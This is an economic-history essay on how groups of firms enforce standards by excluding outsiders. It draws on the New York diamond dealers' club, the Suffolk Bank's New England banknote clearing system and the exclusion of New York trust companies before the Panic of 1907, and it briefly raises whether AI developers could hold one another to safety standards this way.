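# Enforcing standards by excluding outsiders: how groups of firms have done it, and whether AI developers could

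## How a group of firms can enforce a standard by exclusion

A group of firms can enforce a common standard without a court or a regulator by refusing some service to any firm that doesn't meet it. That firm must then meet the standard, find the service elsewhere or do without. Banks, railways, film studios, nuclear power companies and web browser makers have used this method. A newer question is whether the companies that train the most capable AI models could hold one another to safety standards in the same way.

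A *consortium* here is a group of separate firms that agree on a common standard and on how to treat firms that do not meet it. An *outsider* is a firm that never joined the consortium, or that the consortium turned away or expelled. A *refusal to deal* is a decision not to sell to, buy from, connect with or serve a particular firm. It hurts most when the members control a *bottleneck service*, one that a firm needs to reach its customers and cannot easily get elsewhere. The Suffolk Bank of Boston controlled such a service before the Civil War, when it ran the clearing of New England's banknotes.

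### The five steps

1. The members agree on a standard. It has to be definite enough that people who look at the same facts will usually agree on whether a firm has met it.
2. They control a service that firms in the trade want.
3. They detect which firms fall short, through inspections, reports from one another or complaints from the people whom a breach has hurt.
4. They withhold the service, and they do so together, since a single member that goes on supplying the firm can undo the refusal of all the rest.
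5. They readmit a firm that comes back into line.

The last step matters because a firm that cannot be readmitted gains nothing by complying, and may well decide to spend its money fighting the consortium instead.

### Three forms of exclusion

A group can deny outsiders a service that its members run jointly. The World Federation of Diamond Bourses, a group of trading clubs for diamond dealers, has a worldwide arbitration system. When the Israel Diamond Exchange left the federation in 2025, the exchange's members lost the use of that system, according to the trade magazine JCK.

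Each member may also refuse, in its own business, to connect with outsiders or carry their products. The federation's bourses will not trade rough diamonds that lack a certificate from the Kimberley Process, the international scheme against stones that finance rebel armies. The federation's president warned in Diamond World that a member who traded uncertified rough diamonds could be expelled.

A group of firms may also press third parties not to deal with the outsider. New York's diamond club once asked a Jewish religious court to bar a dealer from community life until he stopped publishing a price list, as the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein recounted in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992).

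These forms require different things of the members. The management of a jointly run service can quickly close it to an outsider. A refusal to carry a product depends on every member continuing to refuse, including those that would profit from carrying it. Pressure on third parties reaches furthest because it involves people who never agreed to the standard and may have no interest in it.

### Fines, quality labels and state licences

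A fine leaves a firm in business, but a private group that wants to collect one from an unwilling member soon has to threaten exclusion. The securities industry provides an example. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry, often with powers that rest on a statute. FINRA's *Default Decision* (2016) concerns a broker who had failed to pay an arbitration award and to produce documents that the arbitrators had ordered. The hearing officer barred him from associating with any member firm in any capacity, which shut him out of his trade.

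A quality label works through customers. Buyers who care about the standard can look for the label, but a firm without it can still sell to everyone else. The diamond federation had a label of this kind, a logo for dealers who followed its code of ethics. According to JCK, the federation once planned to amend its rules so that bourse members who broke the code would also face suspension or expulsion. The penalty would then no longer depend on customers noticing a missing logo.

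State licensing is the closest equivalent to exclusion by a consortium, since an unlicensed firm may not trade at all. The state can bind firms that never agreed to the standard, and it can use police and courts against those that disobey. But licensing needs legislation, which may take years, and it usually applies only within the country. A consortium can act sooner and in several countries at once, though its members judge their own competitors, a problem that a public licensing authority has to a much lesser degree.

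### Why groups without courts rely on exclusion

A private association can only stop dealing with a debtor and persuade others to do the same, since it has no power to seize his goods or lock him up.

Barak Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, distinguishes enforcement by exclusion from ordinary commercial arbitration, where the loser pays because a state court will otherwise force him to. Judges at the medieval Champagne fairs had no such backing, but they made their rulings known, and nobody at the fair would trade with a merchant who left a judgment unpaid. Richman puts the modern trade associations for diamonds, grain and cotton in the same category. They resemble courts, with arbitrators, rulebooks and appeals, but they enforce their rulings through expulsion and the boycott that follows.

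Scholars disagree about why an industry would enforce its rules by boycott. Bernstein's account of the diamond trade gives much weight to the quality of the private tribunals, which are cheaper and faster than the courts and keep disputes secret. Richman objects that an industry can get most of these benefits without a boycott. It can write its own rules, appoint its own arbitrators and leave enforcement to the public courts, which readily uphold awards under the Federal Arbitration Act. Many industries do this. He also cites Mumbai, the centre of an Indian trade through which, by his figure, 95 percent of the world's diamonds pass. Dealers there have no arbitrators or binding arbitration, and a respected senior figure settles the disputes they cannot resolve themselves. Richman's evidence for this practice is the testimony of one unnamed merchant, which is thin support for a claim about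 a whole trading centre. But his argument from the Federal Arbitration Act does not depend on Mumbai, and it seems a serious obstacle to explaining private courts by their low cost.

Diamond disputes are unusually hard for public courts to handle. *Commerce Without Law* (2017), a review of Richman's later book on the diamond trade, *Stateless Commerce*, lists the reasons to expect endemic cheating: stones are easy to steal, their quality is a matter of judgment, and dealers need credit to buy them. When Bernstein wrote, a New York court could take up to three years to reach a judgment. The court would then award the unpaid seller interest on the debt but little or nothing for deals missed in the meantime, which might be the larger loss for a dealer with no spare cash.

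Private enforcement disadvantages newcomers in particular. Strangers can use public courts, but a system that relies on repeated dealing and the threat of a boycott gives credibility only to people already inside it. Richman regards this barrier to entry as the main reason that such systems are rare and that most of the historical ones dissolved once reliable public courts appeared.

### The New York diamond dealers' club

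The Diamond Dealers Club of New York, which had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it at the end of the 1980s, shows all five steps on a small scale.

The club's standard is that dealers keep their word. An oral offer becomes binding as soon as the parties express agreement, traditionally with the words "mazel and broche". New members also sign an agreement to take any dispute with another member over diamond business to the club's arbitrators. A member who goes to court instead can be fined or expelled, unless the club has declined the case.

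The Diamond Dealers Club gives its members access to the market. Bernstein estimated that members handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds that entered the United States and 15 to 20 percent of the polished stones. Membership also gave dealers access to the trading floors of every other bourse in the world federation, which then had twenty bourses. Dealers could buy stones elsewhere, but at a disadvantage, and in most years there was a waiting list to join. The club now offers a 17,000-square-foot trading floor on West 47th Street and an online trading platform, according to its *Membership* page.

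The club has to do very little to detect violations, because injured dealers report them. Members filed about 150 complaints a year. An estimated 85 percent settled in compulsory conciliation, and Bernstein's figures leave between twenty and forty that went to judgment. The arbitrators rule within ten days of the hearing, give no written reasons and keep the case secret as long as the loser pays promptly. Arbitration makes the later steps easier, because anyone can tell whether a dealer has paid an award, even when honest dealers could disagree for weeks about who was right over a flawed stone.

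If a dealer has not complied with the decision within ten working days, his bourse posts it in its rooms with his picture and notifies all the other bourses. It can also suspend or expel him. According to JCK, the federation's rules then require the other bourses to take their own measures, as far as their countries' laws allow. The arbitrators sometimes also turn to a rabbinical court, which can ban an Orthodox dealer from the community.

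The board sometimes reinstates a suspended bankrupt who has arranged to pay his creditors in full. An expelled member can reapply after two years under the by-laws, but few get back in. Bernstein reports that the arbitrators prefer suspension for this reason, since an expelled dealer has nothing left to lose and may sue.

The system appears to work. Breach of contract is rare, on Bernstein's account, and winners seldom need a court to confirm an award. A loser can still ask a judge to set an award aside on procedural grounds; in one New York case, a group of dealers challenged an award of August 2006 on the ground that the club had no jurisdiction. It is less clear that the threat of losing access to the trading floor is what keeps dealers honest. They told Bernstein that they traded with members and non-members on identical terms and looked only at the other party's reputation, and she concluded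 that they keep their word mainly because they fear for their own. Richman likewise holds that expulsion in itself does a merchant little harm, and that the damage comes when others read it as a sign that he cannot be trusted. If they are right, posting a dealer's picture on the wall matters more than barring him from the trading floor. Most of this evidence comes from the club's by-laws and from dealers' own descriptions of their trade, and insiders may well flatter a system that they run.

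### What decides whether exclusion is worth having

Whether exclusion changes a firm's conduct depends largely on the *exclusion loss*, which is what the firm loses when the members withhold the service, after it has turned to its best substitute. The Israel Diamond Exchange evidently thought its own loss would be small. It had fallen out with the federation over who should speak for the trade on American tariffs, and its president told JCK that his bourse saw no value in staying and had the best arbitration in the world. He had an interest in saying so, but a bourse with its own trading floor and tribunal could plainly manage outside the federation in a way that a single dealer who had not paid an arbitration award could not.

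Exclusion may serve the members' profits rather than safety or whatever other public purpose the standard has. Martin Rapaport was the dealer whom the New York club tried to shut out of community life. The club expelled him in the early 1980s, officially for telling the press that diamond dealers had no ethics. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that members disliked his price list, which gave retailers a better idea of what wholesalers had paid and so squeezed margins. The club also sued him for price-fixing. The publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club, though the commission later dropped the matter. Rapaport went to court over his expulsion, settled and returned as a member, and later sat on the board of arbitrators. After the dispute, the club would not expel anyone until a court had affirmed the arbitrators' decision.

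Bernstein says the boycott failed because Rapaport had broken no contracts and paid his debts, so other dealers had no reason of their own to avoid him. If they had shared the grievance behind the boycott, nothing in the club's procedures would have stopped it. Rapaport's price list is now widely used in the trade, and its publisher runs a trading network that has broader power to exclude members than the club has. Rapaport's *Trading Rules & Code of Conduct* (2026) reserves the right to end a membership "at any time for any or no reason".

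## The Suffolk system: clearing banknotes for members only

From the mid-1820s until 1858, the Suffolk Bank of Boston cleared the banknotes of almost every bank in New England, which means it added up what the banks owed one another and settled only the differences. A banker who stayed out of the system could count much of his loss in gold and silver coin, whereas a diamond dealer's loss from exclusion depends largely on what other dealers think of him.

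### Private banknotes and their discounts

Before the Civil War, individual state-chartered banks issued almost all American paper money. Each banknote was a promise to pay its face value in *specie* (gold or silver coin) to anyone who brought it to the issuing bank's counter. Bankers called this exchange *redemption*.

A bank earned interest by lending out its own notes, and it had to pay out coin only when the notes came back. It therefore benefited when its notes circulated far from home. The greater the distance, the more it cost to send notes back and the harder it was to learn whether the bank could pay. Many banks opened in remote places mainly for this reason, according to Whitney's *The Suffolk Bank* (1878), a short history written from the bank's records by the president of its successor.

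In 1818 a Boston merchant could use the notes of sound Boston banks at face value, but he had to sell all other notes to a dealer at a discount of one percent or more, depending on how far away the issuing bank was and on its reputation. Lake explains in *The End of the Suffolk System* (1947) that the city's banks accepted only Boston notes for deposit, while people used out-of-town notes for everyday payments. By 1824 the Boston banks had more than half of New England's banking capital but, according to Whitney, supplied only one twenty-fifth of the notes in use.

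Boston's banks had already tried a boycott. In 1803 they agreed to stop accepting notes from country banks, meaning those outside Boston. *Lessons From a Laissez-Faire Payments System* (Rolnick, Smith and Weber 1998) describes what followed. Brokers began to buy country notes at a discount and take them back to the issuing banks to redeem for coin, so the notes kept circulating. This was leakage, because suppliers outside the agreement provided the service the Boston banks had withheld. Some of the Boston banks later began buying notes too. Competition cut the discount to 3 percent, then to 1 percent by 1818, when the Suffolk Bank opened, and to about half a percent soon after the Suffolk joined the trade.

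### The agreement of 1824 and what replaced it

In April 1824 two of the Suffolk's directors, John Amory Lowell and William Lawrence, wrote to the other Boston banks with a plan to limit the "enormous issues" of country notes. They thought the Boston banks could win a circulation of three million dollars for themselves. Seven banks, including the Suffolk, contributed 300,000 dollars in their own notes. They appointed the Suffolk as their agent to buy country notes with the money and exchange them for coin at the banks that had issued them. The seven shared profits and losses in proportion to their contributions, and any bank could leave at thirty days' notice. Angry country bankers called the group the "Holy Alliance".

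The seven banks did not rid Boston of country notes, and in May 1825 they agreed that the Suffolk would take the notes from them at face value and credit their accounts at once. The Suffolk also offered accounts to country banks, and the clearing system grew out of those accounts. By 1826 most of the Boston banks had left the joint venture and become the Suffolk's customers, according to Rolnick and colleagues.

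A country bank that joined left a permanent deposit with the Suffolk, which paid no interest on it. The bank also kept a second balance there, large enough to cover its notes as they arrived. In return, the Suffolk redeemed the member's notes at face value, whoever brought them in, and gave the member full credit for the notes of any other New England bank in good standing. The Suffolk charged redeemed notes to the issuing bank's account, weekly at first and daily from 1831. A bank that ran short could overdraw at interest. If the overdraft exceeded the permanent deposit, the Suffolk could return the bank's notes to it and demand coin.

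Histories give different sums for the permanent deposit, partly because the terms changed and partly because Boston and country banks paid on different scales. The figures come from Whitney, except the first one for Boston banks, which is from Rolnick and colleagues.

| Date | Bank | Permanent deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1819, before the clearing system | Country banks wishing to buy back their notes at the discount the Suffolk had paid | $5,000, with exemptions for banks that kept all their Boston deposits at the Suffolk |
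| From the mid-1820s | Country banks in the clearing system | $2,000 for a capital of up to $100,000, and more for larger banks |
| From the mid-1820s | Boston banks | $30,000 |
| About 1833 | Boston banks | $15,000 at the least |
| 1834 | Boston banks | $10,000 |
| From May 1835 | Boston banks | $5,000 |

The charge for country banks in the system was about 2 percent of capital (Clement 2010, *The Suffolk System*).

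### What a member saved

Suppose that people present 10,000 dollars of a country bank's notes, and that the bank itself holds 9,000 dollars of notes from other banks.

If the bank is a member, it sends the 9,000 dollars of other banks' notes to the Suffolk, which credits them in full and charges the bank 10,000 dollars for its own notes. The bank's account falls by 1,000 dollars, and it only has to replace that amount.

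An outsider must come up with 10,000 dollars in coin. It still owns the 9,000 dollars of other banks' notes, but must collect on them itself, by sending messengers to each issuing bank or selling the notes to a broker. At a discount of half a percent, the sale would cost it 45 dollars.

The 45 dollars would hardly have troubled a bank, but the coin was a serious matter because banks kept so little of it. Whitney reports that in 1836 they held one dollar of specie for every thirteen and a half dollars of notes and deposits. At that ratio, 10,000 dollars was the entire reserve of a bank that owed the public 135,000 dollars. Membership also cost a bank the interest it could have earned on its deposit. A small bank that could have lent its 2,000 dollars at 6 percent gave up 120 dollars a year.

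### How the Suffolk treated outsiders

Unlike the Boston banks in 1803, the Suffolk accepted outsiders' notes. Whitney insists that it took the notes of every sound New England bank at face value, whether or not the bank kept an account with it. This made the sanction stronger, because anyone in Boston who held an outsider's notes could pass them on without loss. The notes therefore collected at the Suffolk, whose messengers took them back to the issuing bank in bulk and asked for coin. The outsider could not pay with other banks' notes, and it did not get the credit that came with an account. It could avoid the messengers by having another Boston bank redeem its notes, but then it needed funds at that bank.

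A bank could not always pay when the Suffolk redeemed its notes in bulk. Early in 1824, before the seven banks made their agreement, a Suffolk messenger arrived at a bank in Springfield, Massachusetts, with 22,600 dollars of its notes. The bank could not pay in full, and after much delay the messenger accepted a draft on Boston for 5,000 dollars of the sum. The Worcester Bank kept its deposits with a competitor, the New England Bank, and refused to join. Financial History (2019) reports that the Suffolk built up more than 38,000 dollars of the Worcester Bank's notes, half of those in circulation, and demanded coin for them. The Worcester Bank agreed to pay but was slow to do so, and the Suffolk's agent had its property legally seized.

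In 1852 the bank at South Royalston, Vermont, asked the Suffolk for special terms. The Suffolk refused, since it gave every country bank the same terms, and sent a messenger to redeem $10,000 of the bank's notes. Instead of paying, the bank had the notes seized under Vermont law and the messenger arrested. The Suffolk then announced it would take no more South Royalston notes. Other Vermont banks stepped in to settle the dispute, and the South Royalston bank accepted the usual terms. So a bank could end its exclusion at any time by paying the deposit and keeping its account in order.

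The Suffolk was also using an ordinary legal right, unlike a diamond bourse that expels a dealer. Every noteholder could demand coin, and a bank that failed to pay faced penalties under its charter. When two Nantucket banks could not redeem their notes in the mid-1820s, they had to pay the Suffolk damages of 2 percent a month from the day of its demand. Although the system was private, its main threat got much of its force from the courts and bank charters.

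A state could also weaken the threat. Maine passed a law that gave its banks some time before they had to pay coin. The Veazie Bank of Bangor, which had helped to get the law passed, used the time to gather funds in Boston, and a friendly broker exchanged them for cheques on the Suffolk. The broker then demanded coin from the Suffolk for the cheques, and the Veazie Bank used that coin to meet the demand from the Suffolk's messenger.

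### Discipline among the members

The Suffolk's hold over its members came mostly from their debts to it. Country banks wanted to keep as many notes in circulation as they could, and overdrafts let them do so. The Suffolk could call in a bank's overdraft and threaten to return its notes for redemption. In April 1836 it sent such letters to 44 banks that had overdrawn a total of $664,000, and by December 1841 the number of banks had reached 103.

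The Suffolk also took an interest in how members lent. In 1842 its president told the head of the Bank of Woodstock, Vermont, that too many of the bank's loans were of a kind borrowers might not repay on time, and asked him to change them. The Suffolk turned away new banks when it doubted that the public could safely accept their notes, even if the Suffolk could protect itself.

If a member failed, the Suffolk alone bore the loss on the overdraft and on any of the member's notes it held. Clement, reporting research by Warren Weber, puts members' average debts to the Suffolk at about $700,000 in the 1830s and 1840s and about $1 million in the 1850s, when the Suffolk's capital was roughly $1 million. Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that state schemes in which banks covered one another's losses kept risk down where the banks had both the power to restrain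 one another and a strong incentive to use it. The Suffolk had both, though it was not an insurer.

After the panic of 1837, banks across the country stopped paying coin, so for about a year the Suffolk could no longer threaten anyone with a demand for it. Some banks withdrew, and many in Maine were inclined to. But many others went on redeeming their notes at the Suffolk, and Whitney says that those notes were accepted throughout the country, while the notes of banks that had left were accepted only near home. If he is right, a good number of banks thought the service worth having even when nobody could punish them for leaving. The Suffolk also offered the Rhode Island banks temporary loans to stay in, and they came to owe it more than $350,000.

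### Membership, face value and bank failures

Rolnick and colleagues count close to 300 banks in the system by 1836, and Whitney counts 321 banks in New England the next year. Vermont gave members a tax advantage in 1842, and in 1843 Massachusetts forbade banks to pay out one another's notes, which gave them more reason to clear through the Suffolk. Both laws came too late to explain why most banks had joined by 1836.

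The system's clearest achievement was that New England notes came to circulate at face value throughout the region. In the 1840s the Suffolk also arranged to take New England notes from bankers in New York State at a discount of a tenth of one percent. Competition among note buyers had already removed most of the discount on Massachusetts notes before 1824, so the Suffolk removed only the last half percent or so. Its effect was probably larger in the other New England states, whose notes had traded at a greater discount.

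The work was also cheap for its scale. Whitney calculates that in 1857 the Suffolk sorted and counted $400 million in notes at a salary cost of ten cents per thousand dollars. Twenty years later, the federal redemption office in Washington spent over seventy cents on the same task. Whitney was defending his own bank's record, but the federal notes carried numbers that made them easier to sort, so the comparison is not obviously biased in the Suffolk's favor.

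It is much harder to establish whether the system made banks safer. By Weber's counts, as Clement reports them, 24 of 354 banks (6.8 percent) failed in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont, compared with 47 of 325 (14.5 percent) in Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance if banks failed independently, but they fail in clusters, and the comparison has other weaknesses.

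The two groups of states had different banking laws and different economies, and either could account for some of the gap. New England also has no useful group of outsiders for comparison, because nearly every bank had joined and the Suffolk rejected new banks that it thought unsafe, which might have done badly under any system. Even if the Suffolk did reduce failures, the counts don't show whether it did so by threatening weak banks or by lending to them. Rolnick, Smith and Weber (2000), in *The Suffolk Bank and the Panic of 1837*, found that the Suffolk kept lending heavily to other banks during and after the panic, when most other large banks did not. They compared the economies of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania and found signs that this lending had helped, but say that ruling out other explanations would take more research.

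Other evidence also suggests that the discipline was rather loose. The number of New England banks nearly doubled between 1830 and 1837. Some of the new ones borrowed coin for a day so that the state's commissioner could count it, then replaced it with their shareholders' promises to pay. In the late 1830s the Suffolk lost heavily on banks in Maine and had to accept real estate to settle some debts. The Suffolk could punish a bank for overdrawing its account, but it could not make the region's banks hold large reserves, and by 1857, after more than thirty years of the system, they held specie worth less than 9 percent of their notes and deposits.

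### A public service or a profitable monopoly

*The Suffolk Banking System Reconsidered* (Rolnick and Weber, 1998) argues that the Suffolk Bank alone owned and ran the system, for the benefit of its shareholders. It rejects outright the view of some historians that the system was the work of a group of large Boston banks that wanted a sound currency for the region and made little money from it.

Bank dividends and share prices strongly support the view that the Suffolk ran the business alone. Until 1833 it paid about the same dividend as other Massachusetts banks. From 1834 to 1858 its dividend was consistently about two percentage points higher, and in 1839 it gave its shareholders an extra dividend of a third of their capital. In every year of that period except 1839 and 1840, the lowest price of a Suffolk share was above the highest price of a share in any other Boston bank. If the other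 large banks had been partners, one would expect their profits to have risen in 1833 too, but they did not. The Suffolk's president told a Vermont bank in 1842 that there had been no association for more than eighteen years. His date was slightly wrong, because the Boston banks were still revising their agreement in 1825, but he was plainly describing a business that belonged to his bank alone.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that note clearing was a *natural monopoly*, a trade in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. When all the banks clear in one place, more of their debts cancel out and they have to ship less coin. The clearing bank also learns which banks are short of funds, and this helps it lend to them safely. The Suffolk's profits rose at about the time it became the largest lender to other banks in Massachusetts.

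Calomiris and Kahn (1996), in *The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems*, view the system more favourably. They find that outlying banks gained from it because they could issue many notes on small reserves of specie. They also argue that its private rules kept banks from taking excessive risks at the others' expense. Because Boston banks did not earn unusually high profits, Calomiris and Kahn see no evidence that those banks used their control of payments to overcharge the rest.

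The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Calomiris and Kahn looked at the average profits of Boston's banks, and an average can hide one very profitable bank. A monopoly may also be efficient, as Rolnick and colleagues accept, if the same service would cost more when provided by several firms. In a commentary published with their article, Randall Kroszner raises two doubts about the monopoly argument. Laws such as Vermont's tax advantage may have protected the Suffolk from competitors, in which case its monopoly was not entirely natural. Steady dividends can also hide uneven profits, so part of the high return may have been compensation for the risk of lending in a panic.

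Country banks had grounds for complaint even if the system was efficient as a whole. *Making the Little Guy Pay* (2002) argues that the large Boston banks pressed the Suffolk to shift its costs onto small country banks. The required deposits fit this account. The average Boston bank of 1824 had capital of about 920,000 dollars, so at the country rate of 2 percent it would have had to deposit about 18,000 dollars. From 1835 it had to deposit only 5,000 dollars. Country banks, unlike Boston banks, also had to keep a second balance to cover their notes.

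On this evidence, it is hard to believe that the Suffolk ran the system for a public purpose. Lowell and Lawrence wrote openly in 1824 of winning business for the Boston banks, and the Suffolk profited greatly from the system that followed. The region benefited from a sound currency that traded at face value, but the Suffolk supplied it because it was profitable.

### The Bank of Mutual Redemption

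Country banks had tried to organise against the Suffolk almost from the start. They met in Boston in 1826 but could not agree on a plan. About ten years later, a group of them tried and failed to get a charter for a clearing bank owned by its customers.

The Suffolk made new enemies in the early 1850s. It began charging the Merchants' Bank of Providence, which cleared for the Rhode Island banks, at least 50 cents per thousand dollars of country notes sent to Boston. In 1853 it told the Boston banks acting as agents for country banks that each agent would be responsible for its clients' notes until it gave notice that it would stop. One agent, the Exchange Bank, refused. The Suffolk warned the Exchange Bank's country clients that it would stop taking their notes, and at least ten of them moved their accounts to the Suffolk. The threat worked in the short run, but the Exchange Bank then backed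 the plan for a rival to the Suffolk.

The rival was the Bank of Mutual Redemption, which obtained a charter in 1855 but took until 1858 to raise enough capital to open. By then 143 banks had bought its shares, more than a quarter of the 504 that Whitney counts in New England. It cleared notes much as the Suffolk did, with a permanent deposit and a working balance, but it paid 3 percent interest on deposits. Its customers also owned it. Rolnick and colleagues think this helped it get started, because a country bank could see from the share purchases that others had committed and that it wouldn't be the only one leaving the Suffolk.

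Banks that had moved to the Bank of Mutual Redemption asked the Suffolk to present their notes there. The Suffolk refused, saying that the new bank kept no deposit with it, and fell back on its old sanction of sending notes back to the issuing banks for coin. This time it had little support. The state's bank commissioners told it either to present the notes at the Bank of Mutual Redemption or to stop accepting them from its depositors. Whitney says that the Boston clearing house, the association through which the city's banks settled with one another, refused to admit the new bank. Rolnick and colleagues, following Lake, say that it admitted the bank on 11 October 1858. Both may be right if the refusal came first.

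Five days later the Suffolk announced that it would give up the business. Whitney dates the end of regular clearing to 1 November, while Osborne, in *Suffolk Bank announces its intention to end the Suffolk Banking System*, says the country-note desk closed on 30 November. The directors recorded that the system could not work without the right to send notes home, and that their opponents had turned the public against the bank for using that right. The threat of sending notes home had lost most of its force anyway, because a country bank could now clear its notes elsewhere in Boston and earn interest on its deposit.

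The Bank of Mutual Redemption could not yet handle all of New England's notes, so the Suffolk continued to take some at 25 cents per thousand dollars, well above the ten cents per thousand it had spent on salaries. The two banks agreed in March 1859 to accept notes from each other, but the agreement broke down a year later in a dispute over who was liable for Rhode Island's notes. Rolnick and colleagues see the failure to share the market as further evidence of a natural monopoly. After the Suffolk stopped competing for the clearing business in 1860, the new bank stopped paying interest on deposits too.

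## City clearing houses and the excluded trust companies of 1907

The Suffolk was a single bank that sold a service to other banks. In October 1853, while it still cleared New England's banknotes, 52 banks in New York City opened a clearing house for cheques and governed it together.

Until then, each bank had sent a porter round the others every day with the cheques it had taken in, but the banks settled their balances only on Fridays. A bank could run up small debts to thirty or more others during the week and lend out the total. At the clearing house the members settled every day, which ended this free credit.

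### What membership was worth

Clearing houses came to supervise their members as well as settle their accounts. Gorton and Mullineaux (1987), in *The Joint Production of Confidence*, trace the change to the growth of deposits relative to banknotes, which made it harder for the public to tell a sound bank from a weak one. The clearing houses responded by monitoring their members and controlling some of their activities. According to Tallman and Moen, in *Private Sector Responses to the Panic of 1907*, members in New York regularly submitted balance sheets for publication, and the clearing house could examine the books of a member it suspected was close to insolvency. A clearing house could also expel a member.

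Membership was most valuable in a panic, when depositors all wanted cash at once. The clearing house then lent its members *loan certificates*, which they could use in place of cash to pay one another. A bank that had $1 million in cash and owed other members $1 million at the day's settlement could pay them in certificates and keep all its cash for its depositors.

Gorton and Tallman (2016) explain in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* that the certificates were a joint liability of the members. When the banks stopped paying out cash freely, the clearing houses also stopped releasing information about individual banks. In *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States*, Gorton (1985) compares the members in a panic to a single firm that insured its depositors. Banks that might have to cover one another's losses had good reason to care who joined.

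### Clearing through an agent

A firm that did not belong to the clearing house could still have its cheques cleared if a member agreed to act as its agent. The firm kept a deposit with the member, which took the firm's cheques to the clearing house along with its own.

New York's trust companies relied on this arrangement. Trust companies had state charters and had originally managed estates and private fortunes. By 1900 many also took interest-bearing deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. Federal law required New York's national banks, which had federal charters, to hold cash equal to 25 percent of their deposits and barred them from investing in real estate or shares. Trusts could invest in both, and they kept much less cash. Tallman and Moen put their cash at about 5 percent of deposits, but state figures for 1901, cited in Bell's *The Growth and Development of the Banking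 Activities of Trust Companies* (1928), were below 2.5 percent.

Exclusion from the clearing house was much weaker because member banks could act as agents and clear cheques for the trusts. A member that did this gained a large depositor, while the risk from the trust's low reserves fell on every bank in the city. By 1903 the trusts had nearly $80 million on deposit with the banks. Bankers complained that they cleared the trusts' cheques for free and paid them interest, but they kept competing for the deposits.

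So a trust lost little in an ordinary year by staying outside the clearing house. A clearing agent could not give it a claim on the members' loan certificates, but that mattered only in a panic. New York had no major panic between 1896 and 1907, when the trusts were growing fastest.

In November 1899 the clearing house set conditions for trusts that cleared through its members. A trust had to have been in business for a year, let a committee examine it and submit a weekly statement that included its cash and deposits. These rules gave the clearing house regular information about the trusts' finances, though Bell dismisses them because they did nothing about reserves.

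### The reserve rule of 1903

On 11 February 1903 the clearing house announced that any trust clearing through a member would have to hold a minimum amount of cash. Tallman and Moen describe many of the trusts as full members at the time, but the rule, as Bell quotes it, refers to trusts that cleared through members.

| Institution | Reserve required against deposits |
|---|---|
| National banks in New York City | 25 percent, in cash |
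| Trusts clearing through a member, from June 1903 | 5 percent, in cash |
| The same trusts, after June 1904 | Between 10 and 15 percent, in cash, as the clearing house decided |
| All New York trusts, under a state law of 1906 | 15 percent, of which only a third had to be cash in the vault |

The clearing house said it was acting to keep the city's finances stable, not because of competition. Its members had been losing deposits to the trusts for years, but the rule required less of a trust than federal law did of a national bank, and Bell thinks the rule was a fair response to a real danger.

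The trusts replied that their deposits turned over slowly and that the $80 million they kept at the banks was a large enough reserve. The first argument had some merit, but the second was weak because the banks held only a quarter of that money, about $20 million, in cash.

Compliance would have been expensive. A trust with $60 million in deposits and 5 percent in cash would have had to set aside another $3 million to reach the 10 percent minimum, giving up $120,000 a year if it could have lent that money at 4 percent. A 15 percent minimum would have required twice as much extra cash. In return, the trust would have kept a clearing service that it used little. At the end of 1906 the trusts had $926 million in deposits, almost as much as the clearing-house banks' $977 million, but their clearings were only about 7 percent as large.

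Seventeen trusts were still in the arrangement when the first step took effect on 1 June 1903. Most soon left rather than build the larger reserve. They discussed setting up their own clearing house but never did.

Leaving the clearing house did the trusts no visible harm at first. By Bell's figures, deposits at New York's trusts rose by about 25 percent between 1902 and the end of 1906, compared with 3 percent at the clearing-house banks, though the two trust figures may not cover exactly the same companies. The trusts had been growing faster than the banks since the 1890s, so this doesn't prove that leaving helped them.

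The clearing house had wanted the trusts to hold more cash, but most of them held no more than before and no longer sent it weekly statements. By 1907 it had almost no authority to examine them, according to *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank* (Moen and Tallman, 1999).

### The run on the Knickerbocker Trust

On 16 October 1907 the speculator F. Augustus Heinze failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors began withdrawing money from the banks connected with him and his associate Charles W. Morse. Several of these banks belonged to the clearing house, which examined the Mercantile National Bank, declared it solvent and promised to support it if Heinze and his board resigned. Morse had to give up his banking interests over the weekend. The Mercantile opened under new management on Monday, 21 October, and the run on it stopped.

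The Knickerbocker Trust, the city's third-largest trust, had no such protection. On Friday, 18 October, news broke that its president, Charles T. Barney, was an associate of Morse, and depositors began to withdraw their money. According to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*, the National Bank of Commerce, which cleared the Knickerbocker's cheques, lent it money to meet the withdrawals and on Monday asked the clearing house for a loan on its behalf. The clearing house refused because it kept its resources for its members.

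The next request went to the banker J.P. Morgan, who sent Benjamin Strong of Bankers Trust to look at the Knickerbocker's books. Strong could not tell in the few hours available whether the company was solvent, and Morgan declined to help. The same day, the Knickerbocker's board dismissed Barney, and the National Bank of Commerce announced it would stop clearing for the trust.

Tallman and Moen say that the bank's reason is unclear. It had already lent to the Knickerbocker and had just learned that the other members would not share the risk, which may be enough to explain its decision. The terms on which the Knickerbocker was still clearing through a member four years after the reserve rule are also unclear; it may have been one of the few trusts that complied. Depositors took the announcement as a vote of no confidence, much as diamond dealers do when a bourse posts a colleague's picture.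 On Tuesday they queued for about three hours before the Knickerbocker closed just after noon. Most accounts put the withdrawals at about $8 million, though one gives a little over $6 million.

The run then moved to the Trust Company of America, the second-largest trust, which had nearly $60 million in deposits. Tallman and Moen report in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907* that depositors withdrew about $1.5 million on Tuesday, $13 million on Wednesday and $8 million to $9 million on Thursday. Strong began examining this company too, after two in the morning on Wednesday, and told Morgan that afternoon that it was basically sound. Morgan got about $3 million to the company just before closing time. Over two weeks it paid out $47.5 million.

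### How the panic reached the members

The trusts were large lenders to stockbrokers. As depositors withdrew their money, the trusts called in loans, and brokers had to find money elsewhere or sell shares. The interest rate on overnight loans at the stock exchange rose from 9.5 percent to 70 percent on the day the Knickerbocker closed and reached 100 percent two days later. National banks had also lent heavily against shares, so a forced sale by the trusts threatened the value of the banks' collateral.

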